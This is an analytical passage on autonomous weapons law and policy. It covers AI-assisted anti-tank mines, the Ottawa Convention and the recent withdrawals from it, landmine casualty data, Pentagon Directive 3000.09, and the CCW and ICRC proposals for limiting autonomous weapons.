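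Sauer imagines a successor that keeps the cable and adds a heat-sensitive camera, a microphone and software trained to recognise the Russian T-72 tank. It would fire only if the vehicle weighed as much as a tank and matched a T-72 in appearance, sound, heat and exhaust. Soldiers could switch it on and off remotely over an encrypted network.

Sauer judges the mine by whether it allows "meaningful human control", which for him means that the user can foresee what the weapon will do, take back control, and be held responsible for the result. He argues that the new mine would do better than the old one on all three. The user could predict more accurately what it would hit and could turn it off, so the person who activated it would be easier to hold to account. Sauer has argued that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, but he points out that states have long accepted anti-tank mines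 that fire by themselves. The AI would not take a decision away from a person, because the cable already selects the target.

This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the old PARM but rejects the new one because it contains AI. The law also gives it some support beyond Sauer's own reasoning, because attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon. A state that owned both mines would find it hard to justify using the less discriminating one on a road that civilians use.

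But the new mine looks better next to the old PARM than it would next to a mine that a soldier fires after looking through a camera. That design would leave the decision to fire to a person, and Sauer's networked mine would already have the camera and the link. The main reasons to let the mine fire on its own are that the link may fail or that one soldier cannot watch enough roads. Sauer acknowledges the first problem and asks whether a mine that loses its link should disable itself, but leaves the question open.

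Requiring a vehicle to pass all four checks, on weight, appearance, heat and sound, also means missing some tanks. If, for example, a real T-72 passed each check 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of the time, so the mine would let nearly one tank in five drive past. If passing at least three checks were enough, the mine would fire at almost 99 per cent of tanks. A commander expecting an invasion would be tempted to choose that setting, but it would also make the mine more likely to fire at a heavy tracked excavator.

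### What one error in a million would mean

Sauer asks what error rate would be acceptable, and mentions one false positive in a million and one in ten million. He does not specify what the rate is measured against. Suppose it is the chance that the mine fires at any one civilian vehicle that passes, and that 50,000 civilian vehicles pass while the mine is active. That is 500 a day for 100 days, as on a fairly quiet country road. If the errors are independent, meaning that one has no bearing on the next, the chance that a mine wrongly fires is:

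1 − (1 − error rate)^50,000

| | One error per million | One error per ten million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a given mine wrongly fires | about 5% | about 0.5% |
| Expected wrongful firings among 1,000 such mines | about 49 | about 5 |

Even an error rate of one in a million would lead to about 49 attacks on civilian vehicles, possibly including a bus, if 1,000 mines were deployed.

The number of vehicles that pass matters as much as the error rate. If the mines deactivated after 30 days, 15,000 vehicles would pass each one, and the expected number of wrongful firings at one error per million would fall from 49 to about 15. If they stayed live for six months, the number would rise to about 86. This is a particular problem for networked mines because, as Senft notes, a mine under remote control need not self-destruct, so an army could leave it in place much longer. He cites an American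 requirement for a new top-attack mine that can stay in standby for six months and in a pre-armed mode for 30 days. Remote control reduces the danger to civilians only if soldiers keep the mines off most of the time.

The assumption of independent errors is generous, because mistakes would probably cluster around certain vehicles. Suppose one civilian vehicle in 10,000 is a tracked excavator, and the mine fires at 1 per cent of those and at no other civilian vehicles. The error rate averaged over ordinary traffic is still one in a million, but beside a quarry where excavators pass 100 times, the chance of at least one wrongful firing is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

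It would also be hard to prove that a mine met the standard. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million civilian vehicles to pass without a wrongful firing. On the country road in the example, that would take more than sixteen years. Engineers could replay recordings to the software instead, but the result would be only as good as the recordings, and an enemy might feed the sensors misleading signals. Sauer suggests keeping the cable so that nobody can trick a mine that relies on its camera into firing at a minivan.

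### Article 36's objection

The objection from Article 36, the group for which Moyes wrote, would apply even if the error rate were zero. In *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), the group called weight "a very poor proxy for military status". It thought such a weapon could avoid hitting civilians only if the trigger did not respond to them or if they stayed away from it. It considered the first extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and it doubted that armies could ensure the second, because fences and signs fall into disrepair during a war and people under pressure ignore warnings. A limit on the mine's active life protects civilians fully only if none come by during that time.

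Article 36 was also sceptical of better sensors. Several Western artillery and air-dropped munitions already search for vehicles by heat, and their makers had not made clear whether civilian vehicles could set them off. The PTKM-1R's warhead works in a similar way, and it is also unclear whether civilian vehicles could set it off.

The objection is very strong against a mine that senses weight, magnetism or footsteps, but weaker against Sauer's mine, because a vehicle with a turret, a gun and the sound of a T-72 is almost certainly a tank. A tank is a military objective by nature, so recognising one is much easier than recognising a soldier. Ukraine has its own T-72s, though, so soldiers would still have to switch the mine off when friendly tanks approached. A crew trying to surrender would also look the same as one attacking.

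The more serious problem is that armies also travel in trucks and pickups. A mine that fired only at tanks would let them through, so its owner would have an obvious reason to add trucks to the target profile. The mine would then again rely on a poor proxy for a military target, since a truck may be carrying ammunition or flour. Sauer's argument therefore supports only a narrow class of mine, whose safety depends more on its short list of targets than on the AI.

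Article 36 also worried about the precedent. If a mine may hit military and civilian vehicles without distinction as long as the expected harm is proportionate, the same reasoning would permit an armed machine that drives around and attacks vehicles at random. Sauer avoids much of this problem by limiting his case to stationary weapons. He also wants a binding treaty requiring meaningful human control whenever a weapon operates autonomously.

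### What NATO's eastern members are buying

Poland has placed some of the largest recent orders. In 2023 it ordered 24 Baobab-K trucks, which scatter anti-tank mines automatically, for delivery between 2026 and 2028. A second contract covered more than 10,000 cassettes of the Polish MN-123 anti-tank mine and more than 6,000 mines for soldiers to lay by hand, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Polish defence industry to produce Baobab-K automated mine-laying systems*. Each truck can carry up to 600 mines, according to Army Recognition, so the 24 trucks could lay 14,400 without reloading.

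C4Defence's *Poland builds an Armored Wall* (2026) valued the latest contract, with the Polish manufacturer Belma, at 3.4 billion zloty. According to UNITED24 Media, the firm order is for 600 million zloty, about $166 million, and the rest is an option. Belma is due to deliver several thousand cassettes between 2027 and 2029. Poland has also ordered 45 towed minelayers for the same years, according to TED's notice *Dostawa ustawiaczy min przyczepnych UMP-03* (2026). In January 2026 it confirmed that it would buy a tracked version of the Baobab.

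These purchases seem closer to the American Gator than to the mine Sauer proposes. Defence Industry Europe describes scattered minefields whose density and self-destruct time the user can vary. Price is probably one reason. Under the 2023 mine contract, a cassette holding several mines costs no more than about €12,600. A single Hornet, with simpler electronics than Sauer proposes, cost almost ten times as much thirty years ago.

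Poland, Finland and Lithuania, which have left the Ottawa Convention, all indicated that they would produce anti-personnel mines, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

Mines that governments buy in a hurry could be defective. According to a headline summary in Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian prosecutor said a company had taken $70 million of public money for mines that would not detonate in combat but could explode when soldiers handled them.

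Poland says it could mine its border with Russia within 48 hours, according to Kyiv Post. Keeping mines in storage until the last moment is much safer for civilians than leaving them beside roads for years. But if Russia did invade, the roads near the border might be full of fleeing families while the mines were being laid.

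## The Ottawa Convention and the states that have left it

Poland, Finland and Lithuania can plan to make anti-personnel mines because they have left the Ottawa Convention, the only broad ban on a widely used kind of autonomous weapon. The convention's text does not mention autonomy, so it counts as such a ban only if mines are autonomous weapons, as the ICRC holds. Governments adopted the convention in 1997, and it took effect on 1 March 1999. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

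### What the definition covers

Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", with an effect that disables, wounds or kills. The definition doesn't depend on how long the mine stays active, so the ban covers the timed mines that the United States prefers. In *Anti-personnel mines*, the ICRC lawyers Droege and Brehm (2025) point out that states had debated timed mines at length before the 1996 mines protocol, so those who wrote the ban a year later knew it would cover them. The quality of the sensor makes no difference either. If Russia were a member, it would have to give up the POM-3 even if that mine really could tell a person from a deer.

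The ban does not cover munitions that a soldier fires by cable or radio, such as the Claymore when it has no tripwire and the *jäämiina*, an ice mine that Finland used against the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40. It also does not cover sea mines or anti-vehicle mines, however advanced their sensors.

The Ottawa Convention also does not cover automatic guns. A person's presence would trigger DoDAAM's border gun in its fully autonomous mode, just as it triggers a mine, but the convention covers only munitions that explode when triggered this way. A member could therefore replace its mines with automatic guns without breaking the treaty.

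### Anti-handling devices

Article 2 exempts mines that are designed to be detonated by a vehicle "as opposed to a person" and have anti-handling devices. But it defines those devices narrowly, as ones that activate when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

The exemption does not cover a mine that kills someone who unknowingly brushes against a wire, because that person has not intentionally disturbed anything.

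Members disagree about anti-vehicle mines that a person could set off. Some argue that the exemption is irrelevant because a mine designed for tanks is not an anti-personnel mine. Others hold that a mine is banned if a person can set it off by accident, whatever its maker calls it. According to Handicap International's *Landminen im Faktencheck*, some states have ruled out anti-vehicle mines that a light touch or a tripwire could set off. The broader reading of the ban fits the treaty's purpose better, but the word "designed" gives the other side a real argument.

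### The weaker rules of the 1996 protocol

The amended mines protocol to the CCW has a nearly identical definition, except that it covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. A state could use that word to argue that a mine meant for both people and vehicles was primarily meant for vehicles, and the Ottawa negotiators left it out. The protocol regulates anti-personnel mines where the convention bans them:

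| | Ottawa Convention | 1996 protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mines laid by hand | Banned | Allowed with a timer and a backup, or without them in a marked and guarded area |
| Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance | Banned | Allowed with a timer and a backup |
| Existing stocks | Members destroy them within four years | No general duty to destroy them |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Not covered | General precautions, with timers on scattered mines where feasible |
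| Clearance | Within ten years, unless other members agree to an extension | Without delay after the fighting ends, but with no fixed date |

The protocol also requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find them, equivalent to eight grams of iron. It prohibits mines designed to explode when a detector passes over them. These rules protect deminers more than villagers, because villagers do not usually have detectors.

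The United States, Russia, Ukraine and all five states that have left the Ottawa Convention belong to the protocol. Its main weakness is that most of its rules depend on soldiers doing careful work during a war, such as fencing, marking and recording minefields. An ICRC study in 1996 found that even professional armies rarely did this in battle. A complete ban is also easier to check, because an investigator who finds a newly laid anti-personnel mine does not have to work out whether anyone was guarding it.

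### Stockpiles, land and membership

The convention's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines by late 2025. Governments might never have laid many of these mines, but none of them can now hurt anyone. Greece and Ukraine missed their 2008 and 2010 deadlines and still have stocks. The treaty also lets members keep some mines for training, and Finland kept more than 12,000.

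Clearing land has been slower. By 2025, 31 member states had finished, according to ICBL's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), and Croatia followed in February 2026 after about three decades of work. Of the 32 members that still had a clearance deadline in late 2025, 26 had been working for 20 years or more.

One reason is that deminers spend most of their time searching ground that turns out to be empty. According to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, teams worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, about one for every 1,400 square metres. The 2026 Landmine Monitor gives a much larger area, 388.3 square kilometres in 22 member states, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), so the two surveys evidently count different things. Members can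 also declare land safe after checking records and interviewing residents, and in 2024 this accounted for 80 per cent of the land they released. Both surveys found that clearance fell in 2025, one by 18 per cent and the other by more than 7 per cent.

The convention now has 162 members, after five left and Lebanon joined. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during an armed conflict. About thirty countries have never joined, including Russia, the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, so the treaty does not bind the largest military powers.

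Even so, few governments still lay anti-personnel mines. Rising reports that the 2026 Landmine Monitor found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Armed groups used them in another twelve countries. Droege and Brehm credit the treaty with creating a stigma that also affects non-members. That is plausible, but most non-members were not fighting a war on their own territory, so they gave up little by not using mines.

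### How many people mines hurt

Landmine Monitor recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020. Of these, 1,955 died, 4,930 were injured, and the fate of 44 is unknown. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

These totals include people hurt by shells, bombs and cluster munitions that failed to explode when soldiers fired them. A dud shell can kill a child who picks it up, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because it was supposed to explode on landing. The 2025 edition of the Monitor makes it possible to separate some of the causes for 2024:

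| Cause, 2024 | Casualties | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvised mines set off by the victim | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Everything else, including anti-vehicle mines and duds | 2,662 | 42% |
| Total | 6,279 | 100% |

Old, crude fixed weapons probably do far more harm than any other autonomous weapons in use. Mines that went off because someone came too close killed or injured at least 3,617 people in one year, not counting anti-vehicle mines. By comparison, Patriot batteries killed three people by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

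Factory-made anti-personnel mines hurt more people in 2024 than the 833 they hurt in 2023, and the most since 2011. A treaty between governments can do most about these mines. It has much less effect on improvised ones, because armed groups make them from materials at hand and cannot join the convention. Droege and Brehm report that 54 such groups have formally committed to the same rules.

Syria accounted for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase of 650 casualties in 2025, as its total rose from 1,015 to 1,602. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country for the third year running, but its total fell from 2,029 to 1,891. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the Monitor, called Syria "a post-war crisis" because people were returning to mined land after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell. The increase therefore shows how long mines stay dangerous after a war, and is not evidence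 that the recent withdrawals have already caused deaths.

All of these figures are minimums, and they depend heavily on who is counting. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) gave 745 casualties for Myanmar, with UNICEF as its only source. By November, with more sources, the figure was two and a half times as high. Counts can also be too high. Nigeria reported 577 mine casualties for 2025, while the Monitor counted 296. A UN total was also 577, but a third of the incidents behind it turned out to be air strikes and artillery fire.

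### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. No country had left before. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the departures as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five gave Russia as the reason. Finland said it was responding to its own defence needs after Russia's war "profoundly changed" its security, and that it remained committed to the convention's humanitarian aims, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. Russia's war does not fully explain the withdrawals, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Droege and Brehm cite the commander of the Latvian forces in January 2024 and the commander of the Estonian forces in December 2024 to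 support the view that their countries could do without the mines. Russia's full-scale invasion had lasted almost two years when the Latvian commander spoke and almost three when the Estonian commander did. Estonia gave notice of withdrawal six months after its commander spoke.

The five states had a legal right to leave the convention, which lets any member withdraw on six months' notice. However, a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. The rule also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave early, since a later withdrawal might not take effect until the war ends.

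Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and Finland intends to make one million from 2028, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. It is unclear from Teknisk Ukeblad's report whether the Polish figure includes anti-tank mines, which the convention never covered. If Finland laid its million mines, removing them would take nearly nine years at the rate the whole world destroyed anti-personnel mines in 2025. An army could clear its own minefields much faster with good maps, but it might not have such maps if it had lost the ground or scattered the mines from a distance.

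### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But unlike the neighbours that left, it was already at war, and under the convention a withdrawal made during a war takes effect only after the war ends. In July Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention for as long as the war lasted.

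Landmine Monitor calls Ukraine's suspension of the convention unlawful. The convention has no clause that allows suspension, and its members promised never to use antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. Campaigners at a UN Geneva press conference also cited the article that forbids reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. However, the general law of treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. This is probably Ukraine's best argument, but it is weak, because the convention's rule on withdrawal during war shows that the drafters foresaw members going to war and decided that the ban should continue.

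Ukraine is harder to blame than to find in breach, because Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. Droege and Brehm answer that the laws of war bind each side whatever the other does, and that a government that keeps to the ban protects its own people. The second point is a good one, since mines that Ukraine lays on its own territory will mostly threaten Ukrainians. But Ukrainians also suffer if Russian soldiers reach their town, and the mines may help to prevent that, though whether they do is a military question.

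### Are anti-personnel mines useful?

The governments base their case on what mines do in combination with other weapons. Tollefsen and Evans, who head ICRC units on weapon contamination and on relations with armed forces, describe the traditional roles of mines but argue that they are obsolete. Mines steer attackers into places where artillery can hit them, protect anti-tank mines from soldiers who would remove them by hand, and guard ground that an army has too few people to watch, which matters to countries with long borders and small populations. When the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, Lloyd Austin, then its defence secretary, added a more recent reason, that infantry on foot now led Russian attacks instead of armoured vehicles.

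The ICRC has argued since the 1990s that the military benefits of anti-personnel mines are small. Its 1996 study of 26 conflicts, endorsed by military officers from 19 countries, found no evidence that the mines were indispensable. Attackers with the right equipment got through minefields fairly quickly, and mines worked only when soldiers also covered them with fire. Mines also killed the soldiers who laid them. Tollefsen and Evans describe an 11-kilometre Australian minefield in southern Vietnam whose mines killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded some 250 between 1967 and 1971. That was about a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

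They also argue that technology has overtaken mines. Drones and sensors can watch a border continuously, and guided weapons, unlike buried mines, can be re-aimed when the enemy moves. Studies by Russia's defence ministry and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine found no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had given either side a measurable advantage.

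Parts of this reply are weaker than they look. Tollefsen and Evans concede that the studies of Ukraine rarely distinguish anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines, so a real effect could easily have gone unmeasured. The finding that mines need covering fire is not a reason for an army that plans to provide it to give up mines. Unlike mines, drones need operators and usually a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Russia has plenty of drones and still uses some of them to lay mines.

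Their cost comparison is also flawed. They adjust the 1985 price of an American artillery shell filled with anti-personnel mines to $13,500 in today's money and compare it with a commercial surveillance system at about $2,000. But each shell holds 36 mines, so the price is about $375 a mine, and a surveillance system does not physically stop anyone. Their better point about cost is that the purchase price of mines leaves out the cost of clearing them afterwards.

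They are more convincing on the use of anti-personnel mines to protect anti-tank mines, at least for some designs. They say that a new version of PARM, the German roadside mine, does not need anti-personnel mines around it because of how soldiers deploy it. But Poland is also buying thousands of cassettes of scatterable anti-tank mines, which lie where a soldier on foot can reach them. Drones and artillery could protect those mines too, as long as someone is watching them.

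The ICRC's evidence supports the claim that anti-personnel mines have seldom been decisive, but not that they are of no use on a modern battlefield. For Poland or Finland, the relevant comparison is between a defence with anti-tank mines, artillery and drones and the same defence with anti-personnel mines added. The ICRC has asked governments to carry out rigorous and transparent assessments of the mines' military value. A convincing assessment would have to estimate how much longer the extra mines would hold up an attack, and how many civilians they would injure in the decades after it.

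## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and the UN talks

The Ottawa Convention covers only one kind of fixed weapon, but governments have also tried to write rules for autonomous weapons in general. Those rules have to account for the mines, guns and missile batteries already in service. The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's autonomy directive. The main international effort is a series of talks in Geneva under the CCW, a convention that already has a protocol on mines.

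### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It binds only the American military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without approval from Congress.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after its activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention", even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Under this definition, Sauer's proposed mine, which would fire at any T-72, would select its own targets.

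The directive would not apply to Sauer's mine, though, or to any other mine. Its list of exclusions includes "Mines", with no definition or explanation, and the 2012 version excluded them too. A pressure mine on a farm track and a sea mine with a library of submarine sounds both fall outside the policy, however capable their sensors are.

There is a reasonable case for leaving mines out of the directive. They have their own treaties and their own American policy, most recently Hegseth's memo of December 2025, and rules about testing software add little for a mine that works by a spring and a pressure plate. The case is weaker for newer mines. The directive expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, such as a homing torpedo that picks out a submarine by its sound. If the same torpedo sits in a capsule on the seabed, it counts as a mine and the directive doesn't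 cover it. Hammerhead, the planned successor to CAPTOR, is roughly this kind of weapon.

The exclusion exempts mines from the requirements that the directive sets for the weapons it covers. Designers must let the people in charge of a weapon use "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it attacks. They must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before going on. Few mines could meet that last requirement. Other Pentagon rules still require lawyers to review new mines.

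### The senior review and its exemptions

For the weapons it does cover, the directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

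Several kinds of weapon skip it. The exemption that matters most for fixed weapons has five conditions, and a weapon has to meet all of them:

- an operator supervises it;
- its targets are "materiel", meaning equipment and not people;
- it is for local defence;
- the attack it intercepts is either time-critical or a saturation attack, with too many threats arriving at once;
- it defends an installation with personnel, or a ship or vehicle with people on board.

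These conditions fit a ship's crew with a few seconds to stop a missile. That is the best case for letting a machine fire without waiting for human approval, so the exemption is sensible.

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a similar exemption for supervised weapons defending staffed bases and crewed vehicles, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A service could still have asked the senior officials to approve a supervised gun that selected people, so this was not a ban. The 2023 text drops those words and limits the exemption to materiel targets, so weapons that target people still have to go through the review. The old wording made this clearer, because readers now have to infer it from "materiel", a term that the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

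The 2023 version also widened the exemption. The weapon no longer has to stand at the base it defends, as long as a network connects them. A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels deployed on operations. The best argument for automatic fire is that people could die if an operator takes a few seconds too long, but these vehicles and vessels have nobody on board.

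Neither version protects people inside a target, because an aircraft counts as equipment no matter who is flying it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, with an operator watching, clearly qualifies for the exemption, and the three people whom Patriot batteries killed by mistake in 2003 were all aircrew.

### A mine, a Phalanx and a sentry gun

The directive does not apply to mines, including pressure mines and Claymores with tripwires. No senior official has to approve them under this policy, even though they explode without anyone choosing the victim.

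A Phalanx on a warship in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the definition, since it can find a missile and fire without further input. It meets every condition of the exemption from senior review because an operator is watching, the target is a missile, the attack takes only seconds and there is a crew on board. The Navy or Army would need the review if nobody supervised the gun or if it guarded an abandoned base.

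An unattended sentry gun that fires at people does not qualify for the exemption, because it has no supervisor and its targets are not materiel. Adding a supervisor would solve only the first problem, so the gun would still need both rounds of approval. It could get them, since the directive prohibits no category of autonomous weapon outright.

A sentry gun that needs human confirmation to fire is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, but only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act as an autonomous weapon. DoDAAM's Super aEgis II was designed with such a mode. An American service that bought one would need senior approval even if it promised never to use that mode. This is one of the directive's better features, because such a promise is easy to break.

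The Pentagon's directive requires two rounds of signatures for a sentry gun, which has a camera and might be trained to tell a child from a soldier, but none for a tripwire mine, which can't tell them apart. The stricter rule for guns is partly defensible because a gun can keep firing, so a single software error could kill a crowd, while a mine goes off once. But victim-activated mines killed or injured thousands of people in 2024 alone, and no sentry gun is known to have shot anyone without an operator.

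### A review that nobody had needed

As of 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced the senior review, no weapon had yet needed it. The United States already had many autonomous weapons, including Phalanx, which had been at sea for almost forty years, and Patriot, which had been in the field for thirty-five. Both were exempt from the review, and the policy never covered mines. The review may still have influenced designers, who could avoid it by keeping a person in charge of each shot. That effect can't be measured, because nobody can count the weapons that engineers decided not to propose.

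In June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which meant by the end of September at the latest. No new directive appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon may have finished a draft that it has not released. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of starting over.

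For fixed weapons, a few words in the exemption matter more than the definition. If the update dropped "materiel", a supervised gun that shot people at the edge of a base could skip the senior review. If it dropped "operator-supervised", a Phalanx with nobody at the console could skip it too. Hegseth's drive to get anti-drone guns to American bases faster would not require either change, because drones are equipment and operators can supervise the guns, so an update that made one of these changes would have some other purpose.

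### Are mines an emerging technology?

The CCW dates from 1980 and consists of a framework treaty and five protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 member states, including all the major military powers, and it works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its members first took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013. They set up a formal expert group in 2016, which began work the next year, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair.

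The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025), which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The elements were to address "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", a phrase that dates from the first discussions.

A state could use the word "emerging" to argue that the group should not consider older weapons such as Phalanx and mines. Phalanx entered service in the year the CCW was adopted, and mines have had their own CCW protocol from the start. In den Bosch recalled that the group had at first treated its subject as a future concern, and he listed whether to include existing defensive systems among the points that delegations still disputed.

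The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 did not settle the matter. It does not mention mines or missile defences, and its description of an autonomous weapon includes the word "identify", which delegations had argued over three months earlier.

That argument mattered for mines. In *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a report for a disarmament group that follows the talks, Varella (2025) explains that some delegations used the word to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile. Others seemed to mean drawing up the profile itself. The ICRC warned that the second meaning would exclude many autonomous weapons, because they cannot set their own profiles. That meaning would exclude practically every weapon in the earlier sections, from the SM-70 to Patriot, since engineers or programmers wrote all their profiles.

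The December draft points away from that reading, because a weapon still counts if a human set the target's parameters. But even under the first meaning, a government that wanted to exclude its simplest mines could use Sauer's argument that such mines do not select targets.

Delegations also disagreed about the word "lethal". The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep it, while many others thought it irrelevant. A narrow reading of the word could have excluded guns that fire only at missiles. The draft avoids this by letting a system count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when its users employ it only to destroy objects. France argued for a broad description, saying that including a weapon does not mean banning it. That is the right approach to missile defences, which any workable treaty would cover but allow.

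### The chair's reading of the final text

Shortly before the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood its description of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that the description depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or function.

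This makes it harder for a state to exempt existing defences by their purpose, for example by arguing that the primary function of Phalanx is to protect a ship or that an anti-vehicle mine is for stopping tanks. The Ottawa Convention, by contrast, defines anti-personnel mines by what they are designed to do, and its members still disagree about how "designed" applies to anti-vehicle mines.

In den Bosch also distinguished between a class of targets and a particular group. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target. If they only give the weapon a category and it selects which objects in that category to attack, it counts as autonomous. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction, and under it a mine that fires at tanks in general is autonomous.

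A test based on what a weapon can do counts the Super aEgis II as autonomous even when an operator approves each shot, as would the Pentagon's rule. Taken literally, the test may be too broad, because a Claymore mine can be set off by tripwire and so might count as autonomous even when a soldier fires it by hand.

The chair's statement matters, but it is not part of the text, and a government can dispute it later. Only Türkiye spoke afterwards. It said the characterization of autonomous weapons was descriptive and open to future understandings, which could allow exclusions.

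### Limits in the draft

The December draft also contained measures to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Under these measures, states should limit the types of target that a weapon can attack by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of its attacks. They should make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

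A supervised Phalanx would comply with the draft fairly easily. An American timed mine would meet the provision on self-destruction, but a plain pressure mine would not. Most fixed weapons would have little trouble staying within the perimeter, though a few, such as CAPTOR, launch a torpedo that swims after its target. The draft is weak because it says only that these measures "should" be taken, and its firmer language mostly repeats existing law, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons.

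Some of this may have been cut from the final text. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of ethical considerations. France noted that the report lacked limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits matter little for a mine, which can't change its parameters, but they could matter a great deal for a border gun whose software learns.

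### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants two bans and a set of limits. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, because of either their design or how someone uses them. The second would cover weapons that target people. An ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", as quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

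All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits on their targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on supervision. In a paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting them to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and missiles. For fixed weapons the results would be roughly these:

| Weapon | Under the ICRC's proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mine, with or without a timer | Banned, because it targets people |
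| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Banned, even with a supervisor |
| Sentry gun that needs human confirmation for each shot | Not covered, because a person decides |
| Plain anti-vehicle pressure mine | Not allowed as it is, because a bus can set it off and it never expires |
| Sauer's T-72 mine | Probably allowed, if it is active only briefly |
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Allowed, under supervision |

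The ban on targeting people is easier to verify than the limits, because an inspector can tell whether a gun fires at human shapes far more easily than whether a commander kept it on for too long. The ban also covers automatic guns that target people, which the Ottawa Convention omits and which states could otherwise use in place of mines.

Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would cause more trouble for defences than the table suggests. Phalanx can also fire at small boats, and an attacker's speedboat may be an ordinary civilian boat with explosives in it. That makes it a military objective by use, so the restriction would bar automatic fire at it. A shop-bought drone carrying a grenade raises the same question. A lawyer could reply that fitting a weapon to a drone makes it military by nature, and the ICRC would need a clear answer, because armies are buying anti-drone guns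 to shoot down such drones.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions. It said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye said the group's references to control and human judgment create no new standards and do not require constant direct control. The United States took a softer line, wanting the group to spell out in more detail how existing rules apply and states to share their practices voluntarily.

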